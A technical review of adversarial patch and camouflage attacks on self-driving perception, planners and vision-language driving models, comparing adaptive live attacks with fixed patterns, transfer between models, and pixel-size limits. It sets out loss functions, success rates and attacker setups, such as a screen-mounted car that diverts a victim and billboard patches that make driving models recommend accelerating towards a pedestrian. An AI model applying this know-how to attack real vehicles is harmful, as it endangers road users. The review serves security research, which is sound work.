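The most informative result in *DynamicPAE* is a training failure in which the generator at first produced nearly the same patch for every scene. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the random changes of position, size and colour that they apply during training, as in EOT. These changes make the gradient noisy, and its scene-specific part is small compared with the part that all scenes share, so the network converges on one universal pattern.

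Their remedy is a second task. The generator also has to reproduce the piece of the image that the patch covers, which it can't do without using information about the scene. The combined loss is

$$L=\lambda\,L_{\text{attack}}+(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

During training, $\lambda$ varies between 0 and 1, and the network receives its value as an input. Setting $\lambda=1$ after training selects the strongest attack.

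Comparing the generator with and without the second task gives a rough estimate of how much adaptation helps, because without that task the generator produces nearly the same pattern whatever the input. The figures are average precision under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Detector | Without the second task | With it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 65.6% | 26.3% | 39.3 points |
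| YOLOv5-m | 42.0% | 26.4% | 15.6 points |
| YOLOv5-s | 22.8% | 14.9% | 7.9 points |
| YOLOv3-m | 8.2% | 6.2% | 2.0 points |

Some of the difference may come from better patches rather than more varied ones, since the second task changes training throughout. The range is still wide. Against YOLOv3-m, a nearly fixed pattern already did almost all the damage, so adaptation could add little.

The gain also shrank with a wider range of patch positions, falling from 7.9 points to 4.5 for YOLOv5-s. Hu and colleagues suggest that greater uncertainty leaves less usable information to adapt to. An attacker on the road would have the same difficulty, because they can only estimate what the victim's camera sees.

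Another of their comparisons favours the offline attack. In a three-dimensional simulation with street scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset, a fixed pattern called AdvReal lowered the detector's confidence in the target below 0.5 in 98.3% of cases, and the live generator did so in 93.3%. AdvReal had an advantage because it was trained in that same simulation. On small flat patches, for which it was trained less, it succeeded in 28.7% of cases and the generator in 67.4%.

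Like a prepared attack, the live attack depended heavily on a careful choice of training conditions. When Hu and colleagues added simulated tilting of the patch to the generator's training, its success rate in the three-dimensional test rose from 69.3% to 93.3%.

Hu and colleagues also tested their generator in the CARLA driving simulator, where it changed the surface colours of a vehicle by at most 1% of the colour range. The attacker's camera viewed the vehicle from the opposite side to the victim's. Average precision fell from 51.1% to 3.3%, while AdvGAN, another real-time generator, lowered it only to 34.3%. This is evidence that Hu and colleagues train better generators, but since both attacks work in real time, the comparison does not measure the advantage over a fixed pattern.

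### Choosing when to attack

An attacker working on live input can't go back and alter an earlier frame. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021) studies this constraint in a setting where inputs arrive one at a time and the attacker may alter only $k$ of them. The attacker has to make a final decision on each input as it arrives.

This resembles the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates in random order and must hire or reject each one on the spot. The best strategy for a single post is to reject about the first 37% of candidates, then hire the next one who is better than all of them. Mladenovic and colleagues extend the idea to $k$ choices with Virtual+, an algorithm that uses early inputs to set a threshold for later ones. They also analyse an attacker who has no access to the victim model and can only estimate how vulnerable each input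 is.

The experiments used image classifiers, not driving systems. Choosing the right inputs to attack sometimes let a simple one-step attack outperform stronger methods, so timing can matter as much as the quality of the perturbation. However, the assumption that inputs arrive in random order fits driving badly, because successive video frames are nearly alike and a good opportunity to attack usually lasts for many frames.

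Yoon and colleagues' system also has a switch that determines whether to attack each frame. It compares the expected loss for the agent's chosen box with the average over other possible boxes, and allows the attack only if the chosen box looks better than average. The switch left between 27% and 57% of frames untouched, depending on the setting. Collisions became less frequent in the first two settings and changed little in the third. In traffic, the collision rate rose from 2% to 10%, but with 50 episodes this is a difference of four crashes.

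### Prepared patterns chosen by watching the victim

An attacker can avoid difficult computation on the road by preparing several patterns beforehand and choosing among them. In *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023) put a screen on one small robot car to mislead another's detector. The attack targets a traffic sign elsewhere in the scene, so the pattern never touches the sign that the detector gets wrong.

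The attack uses changing patterns because the parts of the image that most influence the detector shift as objects move closer or farther away. The positions of the screen and the sign relative to the victim's camera were recorded and grouped by similarity, and one patch was optimised for each group. During the encounter, the attacking car chooses which patch to show based on the victim's position.

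The victim in Chahe and colleagues' attack can check its camera against lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A false stop sign in empty space would fail that check, so they optimise the product of three quantities: the probability of the false class, the detector's confidence that an object is present, and the overlap between the false box and the real sign's box. They also train a small network to imitate how a camera records the colours of a screen, a source of error that a printed pattern doesn't have.

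In one illustrated intersection run, the victim's detector mistakes a pedestrian sign for a stop sign, while in a run without the attack the system behaves correctly. This comparison shows that the patches have an effect, but measuring the benefit of switching between them would require another run with one patch left on the screen throughout.

Chahe and colleagues' system responds to the victim's position. JackZebra, which Sun and colleagues describe in *Beyond Crash*, also responds to what the victim has done. It is designed to lead a car off its route to a place the attacker chooses, which takes more than one brief error.

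The preparation is offline. Sun and colleagues optimise patches for five steering directions, from 18° left to 18° right, using six recorded frames for each. Where EOT looks for a pattern that works well on average, they look for one that works in the worst case:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{\delta_b,\,\delta_s}\; L\big(y^{*},\,f(\delta,\delta_b,\delta_s)\big)$$

Here $y^{*}$ is the path that the attacker wants the model to predict, $\delta$ is the patch, $\delta_b$ is a limited change to the rest of the image, and $\delta_s$ is a limited change to other inputs such as GPS. The optimiser alternates between finding the background and signals that most weaken the current patch and improving the patch under those conditions.

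The attacking car selects patches online as it drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim. It uses a rear camera to estimate the victim's distance and direction, then calculates from these how far the victim has strayed from the intended route and whether the victim is pointing the right way. It shows the patch whose steering effect best matches the correction needed. At a red light, it switches the patch off so that the victim stops normally.

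Sun and colleagues tested JackZebra in simulation against two driving models, SimLingo and TCP, and report high success rates with both. An attack succeeded if it brought the victim car to within a few metres of the chosen place before a time limit. Against SimLingo, JackZebra succeeded on 34 of 39 routes: 12 of 13 with one junction, 12 of 13 with two and 10 of 13 with three. Sun and colleagues attribute the decline to the victim's own navigation, which steers more strongly back towards the original route as the car gets farther from it. Two of the five failures were software crashes, and the other three involved turns sharper than 90°. The routes were short, averaging 175 metres even with three junctions.

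One JackZebra example shows how live selection might help. The victim car was due to turn left at a junction, but the attacker wanted it to go straight. When the car began to drift left, JackZebra switched to a patch for a 6° correction to the right, then returned to the neutral patch once the car had crossed.

Sun and colleagues report no experiment with the live adjustment switched off, so nobody can tell how many of the 34 successes depended on it. A fair test would repeat the same routes with a sequence of patches fixed in advance, regardless of the victim's movements. It would also include runs with a blank screen, because a driving model may follow a car 12 metres ahead even when the car displays no pattern.

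The test on a small physical car used a preset sequence of patterns without live feedback, so it would count as an offline attack under the definition based on timing. It is evidence that patches on a screen can steer a real camera-guided vehicle, but the evidence for the complete system, with its feedback loop, comes from simulation.

Feedback also can't fix every failure. On one simulated route, Sun and colleagues tried 14 combinations of weather and light, and the attack failed to complete the route in three. Heavy rain blurred the patch in two. In the third, at sunset, the attacking car's turn caused a reflection that changed the patch's colours. The rear camera can show that the victim is no longer following, but switching to another patch from the bank helps little if the victim's camera can't see any of them properly.

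### Fixed patterns that the attacker can switch on

A simpler form of adaptation leaves the printed pattern alone and changes the conditions around it. In *SwitchPatch*, the attacker can project coloured light onto the patch or place an object, such as a traffic cone, near it. In one example, the model recognises a patched stop sign correctly until green light falls on it, and then fails to detect it. When a cone is placed beside the sign, the model classifies it as "No Passing".

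For this to work, one pattern has to satisfy two conditions:

$$f(x')=y_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x'\oplus c)=y_2,\quad y_1\neq y_2$$

The patched object is $x'$, and $\oplus\,c$ means adding the trigger $c$ to the scene. The two conditions compete because a pattern strong enough to cause the error may cause it without the trigger. The theoretical analysis in *SwitchPatch* shows that a solution exists when, roughly, the pixel changes that damage the prediction with the trigger present don't also damage it when the trigger is absent, and their effect is large enough. Some models may not meet these requirements. The analysis also finds that each additional goal makes a suitable pattern harder to find, so one patch can't hold an unlimited number of responses.

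The tests cover sign classification, object detection, depth estimation and image segmentation, and include trials with an unmanned ground vehicle. The patterns rely on offline preparation, including EOT over changes in colour and brightness.

TPatch, the earlier sound-triggered design by Zhu and colleagues, disrupts the camera's image stabilisation. According to *SwitchPatch*, this requires the same camera model as the victim's, detailed knowledge of its sensor, and costly ultrasonic equipment close to the target. Using coloured light or traffic cones as triggers avoids these requirements.

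Triggers almost remove the time limit, because the attacker only has to decide when to act, but they allow much less adaptation than a generator does. A projector can respond to a particular approaching car, while a cone placed by hand stays there for every car that follows. Neither can correct the pattern if the car approaches from an angle the attacker didn't prepare for.

### What the attacker needs

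| Design | Needed during the encounter | Knowledge of the victim's model |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Malware with access to the camera feed | A detector to train against; the tests used YOLOv5 on both sides |
| Hu and colleagues | A camera and a display | Weights in the main tests |
| Chahe and colleagues | A screen on a vehicle and the victim's position from lidar | Full access to the detector |
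| Sun and colleagues | A screen on the car in front, a rear camera and GPS | Weights or a similar model; a second version relies on transfer |
| *SwitchPatch* | A printed patch and control of a light or nearby object | Full access in one version, none in the other |
| TPatch | A printed patch and ultrasonic equipment near the target | Details of the camera as well as a model to optimise against |

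Supporters of prepared attacks can reply that these requirements limit the threat. Getting malware into the camera feed is much harder than getting access to a road sign, and an attacker who managed it could freeze or completely replace the image. Subtle noise helps such an attacker mainly by avoiding detection, which is why Yoon and colleagues keep their perturbations small.

An attacker using a screen mounted on a vehicle doesn't have to break into the victim's systems, but must stay in front of one particular car throughout the attack, matching its speed and turns and keeping other vehicles out of the gap. By contrast, an altered printed sign can affect hundreds of cars after the attacker has left.

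Attacks that change their pattern in response to live input can also depend more on knowledge of the target model. Hu and colleagues optimised attacks against one detector, the surrogate, and tested them on others. Their live generator beat a fixed pattern by 18.4 percentage points when the surrogate was robust, but did slightly worse than the fixed pattern when the surrogate was small. They suggest that the generator's more complex output may fit the surrogate too closely.

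How strong the offline reply is depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants to disrupt traffic in general gains little from a method that requires a separate vehicle for each victim. Sun and colleagues instead consider an attacker who wants to divert a particular passenger or a van carrying cash. That attacker doesn't need to affect other cars, and a rear screen may not look suspicious, since some vehicles already carry them for advertising.

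## How much a fixed attack loses across frames and perception models

A fixed pattern can be less effective on a new road for two reasons. It may be a compromise between frames that each need a different pattern, or the attacker may have optimised it on frames unlike the new ones. Training on more varied images can help with unfamiliar frames, but only adapting the pattern to each frame avoids the compromise. Researchers therefore need to measure the two effects separately.

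### One pattern for every scene, or one for each

The inequality for live attacks also holds for a set of $N$ recorded images. On any single image, a fixed pattern can do no better than the best pattern for that image, so its average can't be higher either:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}L(\delta,x_n)\;\le\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_{\delta}\;L(\delta,x_n)$$

The best universal perturbation (left) matches the best per-frame perturbations (right) only if one pattern is best for every image.

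Here is an invented example with three patterns and two scenes. The figures are success rates.

| Pattern | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

An attacker who can choose a pattern for each scene uses A in scene 1 and B in scene 2, for an average of 0.85. An attacker who must use the same pattern in both scenes does best with C, which averages 0.60. The difference of 0.25 is the adaptation gain. Better preparation can't close this gap, because the attacker who chose C already knew both scenes.

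Suppose the attacker had images only from scene 1. A works best there, so the attacker prints A. If the attacker then meets the victim in scene 2, A's success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.2. This fall of 0.7 is A's generalisation gap. C has no gap between these scenes, although it is not the best choice in either.

The adaptation gain and the generalisation gap are easy to confuse. In scene 2, a live attack that found B would beat the printed A by 0.8 to 0.2, but not all of that difference comes from adapting, because an attacker with a few photographs of scene 2 could have printed B beforehand. Researchers have to optimise the fixed pattern on the same frames as the per-frame patterns to measure the adaptation gain, and test the fixed pattern on held-out frames to measure the generalisation gap.

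### Fixed and per-frame noise against four planners

Bouzidi and colleagues developed DERAIL, an attack on planners that score a fixed set of candidate paths. With full access to each planner's weights, they compared adding the same noise to every front-camera frame with adding new noise to each frame. They call the second method "online", though it doesn't run in real time. They attacked DiffusionDrive, GTRS-Dense and two close relatives of GTRS-Dense. GTRS-DP scores 4,096 paths by how well they imitate recorded driving, and GTRS-Aug scores 8,192 paths on both imitation and safety.

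NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, scored the planners from 0 to 1 on each scene. A planner scores zero if it causes a collision or leaves the drivable area. Otherwise, its score depends on progress, comfort, driving direction and how close the car comes to a collision. The table gives the score drop as a percentage of the score without an attack.

| Planner | Score drop, fixed noise | Score drop, per-frame noise | Collisions, no attack | Collisions, fixed noise | Collisions, per-frame noise |
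|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 41.88% | 57.84% | 0.87% | 34.74% | 44.29% |
| GTRS-DP | 75.60% | 73.77% | 14.72% | 44.71% | 54.05% |
| GTRS-Aug | 50.84% | 65.13% | 13.78% | 35.99% | 44.64% |
| GTRS-Dense | 28.05% | 46.62% | 11.12% | 15.24% | 37.27% |

For three of the planners, fixed noise caused 60% to 78% of the score drop that per-frame noise did, so an attacker who can't adapt still keeps most of the effect on these frames. Fixed noise added 34 percentage points to DiffusionDrive's collision rate, compared with 43 for per-frame noise, but only 4 points to GTRS-Dense's, compared with 26. GTRS-Dense still drove uncomfortably in 38% of scenes under fixed noise, almost as often as under per-frame noise. The benefit of adapting therefore depends on the planner and on whether the attacker wants a crash or just worse driving.

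GTRS-DP is the exception, because fixed noise lowered its score slightly more than per-frame noise did. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that this planner has the same weakness in many frames. That could explain why fixed noise would nearly match per-frame noise, but not why it did better. As in the UniAda comparison, a per-frame attacker could have used the same fixed noise in every frame and done equally well.

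The reversal suggests that the 20-step per-frame search ended before finding the best noise. On GTRS-Aug, the collision rate rose from 50.6% after 20 steps to 60.8% after 50. For GTRS-DP, the researchers also ran the search on a reduced version of the planner, with 4 proposed paths instead of 100, because the full version needed too much memory.

The choice of loss may also have contributed. The inequality applies to the loss that the attacker maximises, and DERAIL's loss is only a stand-in for the benchmark score, so per-frame noise could have reached a higher loss and still done less damage to the score. Per-frame noise made GTRS-DP collide more often, but fixed noise drove it off the road in 68.9% of scenes, compared with 51.7% for per-frame noise.

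Bouzidi and colleagues also report attack success rates, but these are much less informative than the score drops because any fall in the score, however small, counts as a success. By this standard, per-frame noise succeeded 100% of the time against all four planners, and fixed noise succeeded 90% or 100% of the time. Random patterns can also do well on this measure. On one drive, a patch of random texture had a 100% success rate against GTRS-Aug, although the score barely changed and the collision rate stayed the same. Over many drives, random patches succeeded in 42% to 55% of cases, depending on the planner.

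Comparing fixed and per-frame noise gives an estimate of the adaptation gain, but it can't measure the generalisation gap because Bouzidi and colleagues report no held-out drives for the fixed noise. The sample also seems small, since success rates of exactly 90% and 100% suggest about ten drives.

Their patch results are harder to interpret. Across half of the benchmark's test drives, patches raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6%, while per-frame noise raised it to 38.4%. Bouzidi and colleagues say the patch did less because it can't adapt to each frame. But the patch covers only part of one nearby vehicle, whereas the noise covers the whole front image, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of adaptation from the effects of area and position.

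### Moving a patch to another scene

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *ATTA*, a different group from the one behind UniAda, tested patches on scenes for which they hadn't optimised them. They attacked three perception models, which detect obstacles, traffic signs and lanes. Their method uses an attention map $A(x;f)$, which estimates how much each part of the image $x$ contributes to the output of model $f$. The patch minimises

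$$L=\lVert A(x;f)-M\rVert_2$$

where the mask $M$ is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. Reducing this loss makes the model rely more on the patch and less on the road.

They pasted patches into 76 photographs of roads, each containing an obstacle, a sign and a lane. An attack counted as successful if the model missed something, reported something that wasn't there, or misidentified something.

| Task | Success in the scene the patch was made for | Success in other scenes |
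|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection | 100% | 80.1% |
| Sign detection | 100% | 38.8% |
| Lane detection | 97.0% | 23.3% |
| All three at once | 21.0% | 7.5% |

Each patch came from a single photograph, so this test is close to moving pattern A into scene 2. A patch optimised over many scenes should lose less of its effect. The attack on obstacle detection may have kept working well because it needed only one false object anywhere in the image to succeed.

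The patch that did best in its own scene wasn't always the best elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues also tested a patch made with an older method, CW. Against lane detection, the CW patch succeeded in 57.5% of cases in its own scene and 37.3% in other scenes, compared with 97.0% and 23.3% for ATTA. An attack can therefore gain strength by exploiting details of one image and lose that strength when the image changes.

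On public datasets, the same method gave different results. Its success rate on other images fell from 94.0% to 60.5% for obstacle detection, but rose from 91.4% to 97.8% for signs and from 69.3% to 78.2% for lanes. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why the results for signs and lanes differed so much between the two experiments. The size of the generalisation gap evidently depends on the images, so a figure from one collection is a poor guide to the gap on another.

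Each patch was also tested on the tasks it wasn't made for. Patches made for obstacle detection caused errors in only 7.5% of sign tests and 5.9% of lane tests. Patches made for signs or lanes disturbed obstacle detection in 67.0% and 63.8% of tests, slightly more often than obstacle patches did on other images. This is weak evidence that the tasks share a vulnerability, because the obstacle test was the easiest for an attack to pass.

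### Changing the planner

Bouzidi and colleagues optimised fixed noise on one planner and applied it unchanged to the others. Among the three GTRS planners, the noise kept a little of its effect. Noise made for GTRS-DP lowered GTRS-Dense's score from 0.862 to 0.776, while noise made for GTRS-Dense itself lowered it to 0.57. Noise made for GTRS-Dense lowered GTRS-DP's score from 0.875 to 0.808, while GTRS-DP's own noise lowered it to 0.09. The transferred noise thus caused about 30% of the drop caused by the target planner's own noise in the first case and 9% in the second. GTRS-Aug was more resistant, losing only about 0.03 to noise from either of the other two. All these transfers count as 100% successful under the any-fall criterion.

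Bouzidi and colleagues report almost no transfer of attacks between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners, though they give no figures. They attribute this mainly to differences in input resolution and in the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. DiffusionDrive uses a ResNet-34 backbone and shrinks the camera images to a panorama of 256 by 1,024 pixels, while the GTRS planners share a VoVNet-99 backbone and work at 512 by 2,048. The planners also choose their paths differently.

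The resolution argument is plausible given how much the images are shrunk. After cropping, the three camera images form a panorama of 844 by 3,136 pixels. Each pixel that DiffusionDrive receives covers about 10 camera pixels, while each pixel at the GTRS resolution covers about 2.5. If neighbouring camera pixels carry noise of opposite sign, much of that noise may cancel out at DiffusionDrive's resolution but survive at the GTRS resolution.

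However, Bouzidi and colleagues state elsewhere that all four planners use a resolution of 256 by 1,024. If that is right, resolution can't explain the failure. The two families differ in backbone, method of choosing paths and possibly resolution, and the transfer test didn't vary these one at a time. Running the same planner at two resolutions would show how much resolution matters.

An online attacker who computes new noise for each frame still has this problem if they use the wrong model, because the noise will be tuned to that model instead of the victim's. Observing how the victim responds could help, but observing only the road reveals nothing about the victim's weights.

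### When a pedestrian counts as hidden

Detectors are easier to compare than planners because many do the same job on the same images. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) optimised patches to hide pedestrians from one detector, then tested the patches on others. They argue that the way earlier studies measured success overstated how well such patches work.

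Most of those studies used mean average precision (mAP), which extends the average precision described earlier to several classes. A detection counts as correct only if the predicted box overlaps the true box enough, usually with an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a patch shrinks a pedestrian's box to the upper body, or splits it into several small boxes, mAP can fall sharply even though the car can still brake, because the detector still reports a person in the road.

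Cao and colleagues therefore propose a stricter measure, the practical attack success rate (PASR). A pedestrian counts as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps the true box at all. The attack succeeds on an image if it hides at least one pedestrian.

PASR sets a strict standard for each pedestrian but a lenient one for each image, because a crowded street gives the attack many chances to succeed. Even patches of random noise scored between 16% and 23%. The table compares random patches with the paper's own method, P³A. The P³A patch was made with YOLOv2 and INRIA, a collection of everyday photographs of people, and the results are averaged over eight other datasets.

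| Detector tested | Random patch | P³A patch made with YOLOv2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 16.4% | 71.3% | 54.9 points |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 20.8% | 55.5% | 34.7 points |
| YOLOv3 | 17.0% | 50.2% | 33.3 points |
| SSD | 18.2% | 49.5% | 31.3 points |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 23.1% | 50.5% | 27.4 points |
| Faster R-CNN | 23.1% | 47.5% | 24.4 points |
| YOLOv5 | 22.1% | 35.7% | 13.6 points |
| YOLOv4 | 18.2% | 31.2% | 13.0 points |

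Measured above the random baseline, the patch had about a quarter as much effect on YOLOv4 and YOLOv5 as on YOLOv2. It still transferred better than attacks between planner families, which had near-zero transfer, perhaps because all eight detectors perform the same task and a patch can use much stronger colours than faint noise.

Making a patch with the victim's own model doesn't always produce the strongest attack. A patch made with SSD scored 51.0% on SSD but 85.7% on YOLOv3-tiny, more than the 75.3% scored there by the patch made with YOLOv3-tiny. As with GTRS-DP, the optimisation evidently missed better patterns. Some detectors are also easier to fool than others, whichever model was used to make the patch.

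Cao and colleagues were particularly interested in image resolution. Researchers commonly train such patches on photographs around 600 pixels wide, while images in the driving datasets are between 1,234 and 1,920 pixels wide. Pedestrians, and the patches on their chests, take up a smaller part of a driving image. P³A imitates this by adding a blank border to half of the training images, which enlarges them to 1,920 by 1,920 pixels without enlarging the people.

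P³A also changes the loss. Earlier attacks mostly tried to reduce the detector's confidence, which can leave a smaller, less accurate box in place. P³A reduces the product of confidence and IoU, so it penalises boxes that are both confident and well placed. With both changes, P³A reached an average PASR of 54.7% on seven driving datasets and unseen detectors, compared with 46.1% for T-SEA, the method it builds on.

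These rates don't directly measure the generalisation gap. In one set of results, P³A patches made with YOLOv2 scored 23% on images from INRIA and between 38% and 60% on four driving datasets. A likely reason for the higher driving scores is that driving images contain small pedestrians whom a detector easily loses, which would raise PASR even for a weak patch. The patches themselves are unlikely to work better on roads than on the kind of photographs used to train them. A fair comparison needs a random-patch baseline for each dataset.

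In a physical test, Cao and colleagues printed a patch on A4 paper, fixed it to a person's chest and filmed from a car approaching at about 7 km/h. YOLOv4-tiny failed to detect the person for 2.3 consecutive seconds, all within the last 4 metres. Patches from three earlier methods prevented detection for 0.17 to 0.40 seconds. The researchers reasonably argue that misses at close range are the most dangerous. However, a car travelling this slowly would normally have detected the person earlier and stopped, so the result is more relevant to someone who steps out at the last moment.

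### Optimising on several detectors

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's model can optimise one patch on several surrogates. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, do this with a method called AdvAD. It minimises a weighted sum of the losses on the different models,

$$\min_{p}\;\sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m L_m(p)$$

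where $p$ is the patch, $L_m$ is its loss on model $m$, and the weights $\alpha_m$ change during optimisation so that no single model dominates. A patch for several models is a compromise in the same way as a pattern for several frames, so the earlier inequality applies with models in place of images.

AdvAD uses YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates, which leaves SSD as the only unseen detector in the tests. Zhu and colleagues also tried other combinations. The figures below are mAP on COCO, a general collection of photographs. A lower mAP means a stronger attack.

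| Detectors used to make the patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain grey patch) | 58.9% | 47.0% | 56.9% |
| YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.6% | 29.3% | 32.1% |
| YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.1% | 33.9% | 21.0% |
| Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.2% | 28.3% | 29.0% |
| All three | 22.9% | 29.4% | 30.7% |

The patch transfers to SSD, lowering its mAP by 25 points more than a grey patch does. AdvPatch, an older method that Zhu and colleagues trained on a single YOLOv5 model, lowered it by 19 points, so training on a second surrogate model may explain some of the improvement.

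The other results are irregular. Adding SSD helped a lot when YOLOv5 was the only other surrogate, but much less when Faster R-CNN was also used. A patch made with Faster R-CNN and SSD also degraded YOLOv5 more than one made with YOLOv5 itself and SSD. Differences of a few points may therefore reflect how well a particular optimisation run went. Removing the changing weights altered mAP by at most 0.4 points, although Zhu and colleagues credit them with part of the attack's success.

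AdvAD is also less closely tied to driving than its paper's title suggests. The measured results come from COCO and a similar collection, PASCAL VOC, and use the mAP measure that Cao and colleagues criticise. Zhu and colleagues show pictures of their simulated and real road tests but give no success rates.

### Models that describe the road in words

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes camera images and produces text that describes the scene and recommends an action. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) attacked three of these systems, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the CARLA simulator.

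A black-box method optimizes each patch by adding small random changes, querying the model with each version, and estimating from the answers which direction of change works best. The loss measures how closely the model's answer matches the meaning of a target sentence, such as one telling the driver to accelerate because the road is clear. Each patch took about 6,000 queries.

In one scenario, the patch appeared on a bus-shelter advertisement while a pedestrian crossed ahead. In the other, it appeared on a motorway billboard and was meant to make the model recommend turning right, into a barrier. The success rate is the share of frames in which the model recommended the target action.

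| Model | Success at the crossing | Success on the motorway | Pedestrian mentioned, no patch | Pedestrian mentioned, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1% | 79.2% | 92.3% | 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 71.8% | 75.6% | 89.7% | 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 68.4% | 81.7% | 94.6% | 48.2% |

Without the attack, the models recommended an inappropriate action in 4% to 6% of frames. Under attack, LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames but recommended accelerating in 68.4%. If both figures cover the same frames, it recommended accelerating despite mentioning the pedestrian in at least 16.6% of them.

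The similar success rates don't establish that one patch works on all three models. Fernandez and colleagues describe the optimisation as querying Dolphins in one passage and "the VLMs" in another, and they report no test of a patch made for one model on the others. If they fitted a patch to each model, the results show that each model is vulnerable but don't measure transfer between them. They also tested the patches in the kind of scene the patches were optimised for, so the figures don't measure how much the attack weakens in other scenes.

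### How many pixels a patch fills

Fernandez and colleagues found that the patches failed beyond about 30 metres and within 5 metres, and worked best between 10 and 25. A large part of the explanation for the far limit is the number of pixels that a patch occupies. For a camera with images $W$ pixels wide and a horizontal field of view $\theta$, the focal length in pixels is

$$f=\frac{W/2}{\tan(\theta/2)}$$

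A flat patch of width $w$ that faces the camera at distance $d$ then spans

$$s=\frac{f\,w}{d}$$

pixels. A narrower field of view means a longer focal length, so the patch looks larger. The table gives the width of a 1-metre patch in an image 1,920 pixels wide. The figures in brackets give its width after a model shrinks the whole image to 336 pixels across, the input size that Dolphins uses.

| Field of view | Focal length | Patch at 10 m | Patch at 20 m | Patch at 40 m |
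|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 960 pixels | 96 (17) | 48 (8) | 24 (4) |
| 60° | 1,663 pixels | 166 (29) | 83 (15) | 42 (7) |
| 30° | 3,583 pixels | 358 (63) | 179 (31) | 90 (16) |

In the crossing scenario, the 1-metre patch covered 5% to 7% of the image's width at 10 metres, or 96 to 134 pixels in the camera image. Shrinking the image to the input size of Dolphins reduced that to 17 to 24 pixels. The attackers' original pattern was 512 pixels wide, so each pixel that reached the model averaged more than 20 columns of it. At 30 metres, the patch would be only about 6 to 8 pixels wide, enough for a few blocks of colour but no fine detail.

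The same calculation fits the test with the A4 sheet. If the phone's field of view was about 70°, the 21-centimetre-wide patch covered roughly 48 pixels at 4 metres but only 10 at 20 metres. A larger print would extend the range in proportion, but few pedestrians carry anything that large.

Changing the camera's field of view affects the patch's size in the image much as changing the distance does. A patch 17.3 metres from a camera with a 60° field of view covers as many pixels as one 10 metres from a camera with a 90° field of view. An attacker who used EOT over a wide range of distances has therefore also prepared for many focal lengths. Fernandez and colleagues sampled only small shifts in position, brightness and contrast, so their patches were not optimised for such changes in size. An attacker would still need to sample differences in how two systems crop, sharpen or shrink the image,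 because varying the distance does not cover them.

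## Why a pattern made for one car body fails on another

Camouflage takes the shape of the car underneath, whereas a flat patch keeps its shape when an attacker moves it from a saloon to a van. A camera on any side of the car can see part of the camouflage, which is an advantage over a patch, but the attacker has to design the pattern for one body or find a way to make it independent of body shape.

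### How an attacker optimises camouflage

The attacker starts with a mesh, a 3D model of the car built from small flat triangles, and a texture, the image that colours those triangles. A renderer turns them into a picture of the car from a chosen camera position. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) writes this step as

$$X=\mathcal{R}(M,T;\theta)$$

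where $M$ is the mesh, $T$ is the texture and $\theta$ describes the camera. The attacker pastes the rendered car into a street scene, runs a detector on the result and calculates a loss. Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *RAUCA*, give each predicted box a score $h$ and minimise the loss on the highest score:

$$h=\text{IoU}\times p_{\text{car}}\times p_{\text{object}},\qquad L=-\log\big(1-\max h\big)$$

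Here IoU is the overlap between the predicted box and the car's true box, $p_{\text{car}}$ is the detector's confidence that the predicted box contains a car, and $p_{\text{object}}$ is its confidence that the box contains any object. The gradient passes back through the detector and the renderer to the texture. The optimiser adjusts the texture's colours and repeats the process with other views, as in EOT.

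The training images usually show only one car from many views. For the extended version of their method, *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024), Zhou and colleagues rendered 32,768 images, all of an Audi E-Tron electric SUV, from all sides, at distances of 2.5 to 22.5 metres and in 16 combinations of sunlight and fog. The optimisation therefore adapts the texture to different views and weather, but not to different car bodies.

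### Where the shape of the car matters

The renderer needs a rule that links each point of the texture to a point on the car. One common rule is a UV map, which unfolds the mesh onto a flat image, much as a sewing pattern lays out the pieces of a jacket. If $u$ is a position on the flat image, the mesh places it at a point $S_M(u)$ on the car, and the camera projects that point to a pixel:

$$\text{pixel}=\pi_\theta\big(S_M(u)\big)$$

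The optimiser sets the colour at $u$ to suit the pixels where it appears. A different mesh has a different $S_M$, so the same colour appears somewhere else. The person who builds a 3D model chooses the layout of its map, so a region that covers a door on one mesh may cover part of the roof on another. Even two models of the same car can have different layouts. *ACTIVE* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats a UV texture as unusable once the vehicle type changes.

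An attacker could solve the layout problem by matching the parts, door to door and bonnet to bonnet. The two bodies would still differ in shape:

- If the original door is 1 metre long and the new one is 1.3 metres, the pattern stretches by 30% in length, while its height may hardly change.
- A panel that slopes away from the camera looks compressed. At an angle of 60°, it appears half its full height, so a pattern made for the upright rear of a van would look squashed on a sloping tailgate.
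- Windows interrupt the pattern in different places. A panel van has painted metal where an SUV has side windows, so moving a pattern from the van to the SUV cuts part of it away.
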